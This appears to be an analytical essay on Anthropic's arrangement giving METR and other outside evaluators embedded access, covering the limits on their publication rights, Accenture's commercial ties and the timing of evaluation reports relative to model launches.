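In October, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Evaluators on the lowest of three levels, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish.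 The announced terms do not appear to let any evaluator delay a launch.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is fair for access, but a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and no comparable body backs METR. In June, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

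The evaluators also may not be fully independent. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and NPR notes that the two have a separate business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies. In September more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture seems not to meet that condition. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

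An evaluator without a veto can still influence a release by what it publishes. A company will hesitate to launch a model if it knows a critical report will appear the same day, though it may still go ahead. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe and that the company released it anyway. This is a podcast's summary, not the testers' own wording, and "could not tell" is weaker than "unsafe". But under a rule that required the developer to prove a model safe, the testers' uncertainty would have been enough to hold Astra back.

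The timing of publication matters as much as the right to publish. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to publish promptly, interview staff in private and disclose the limits on their access. METR's review of Opus 4.6 came out weeks after the model's launch, too late to affect it.
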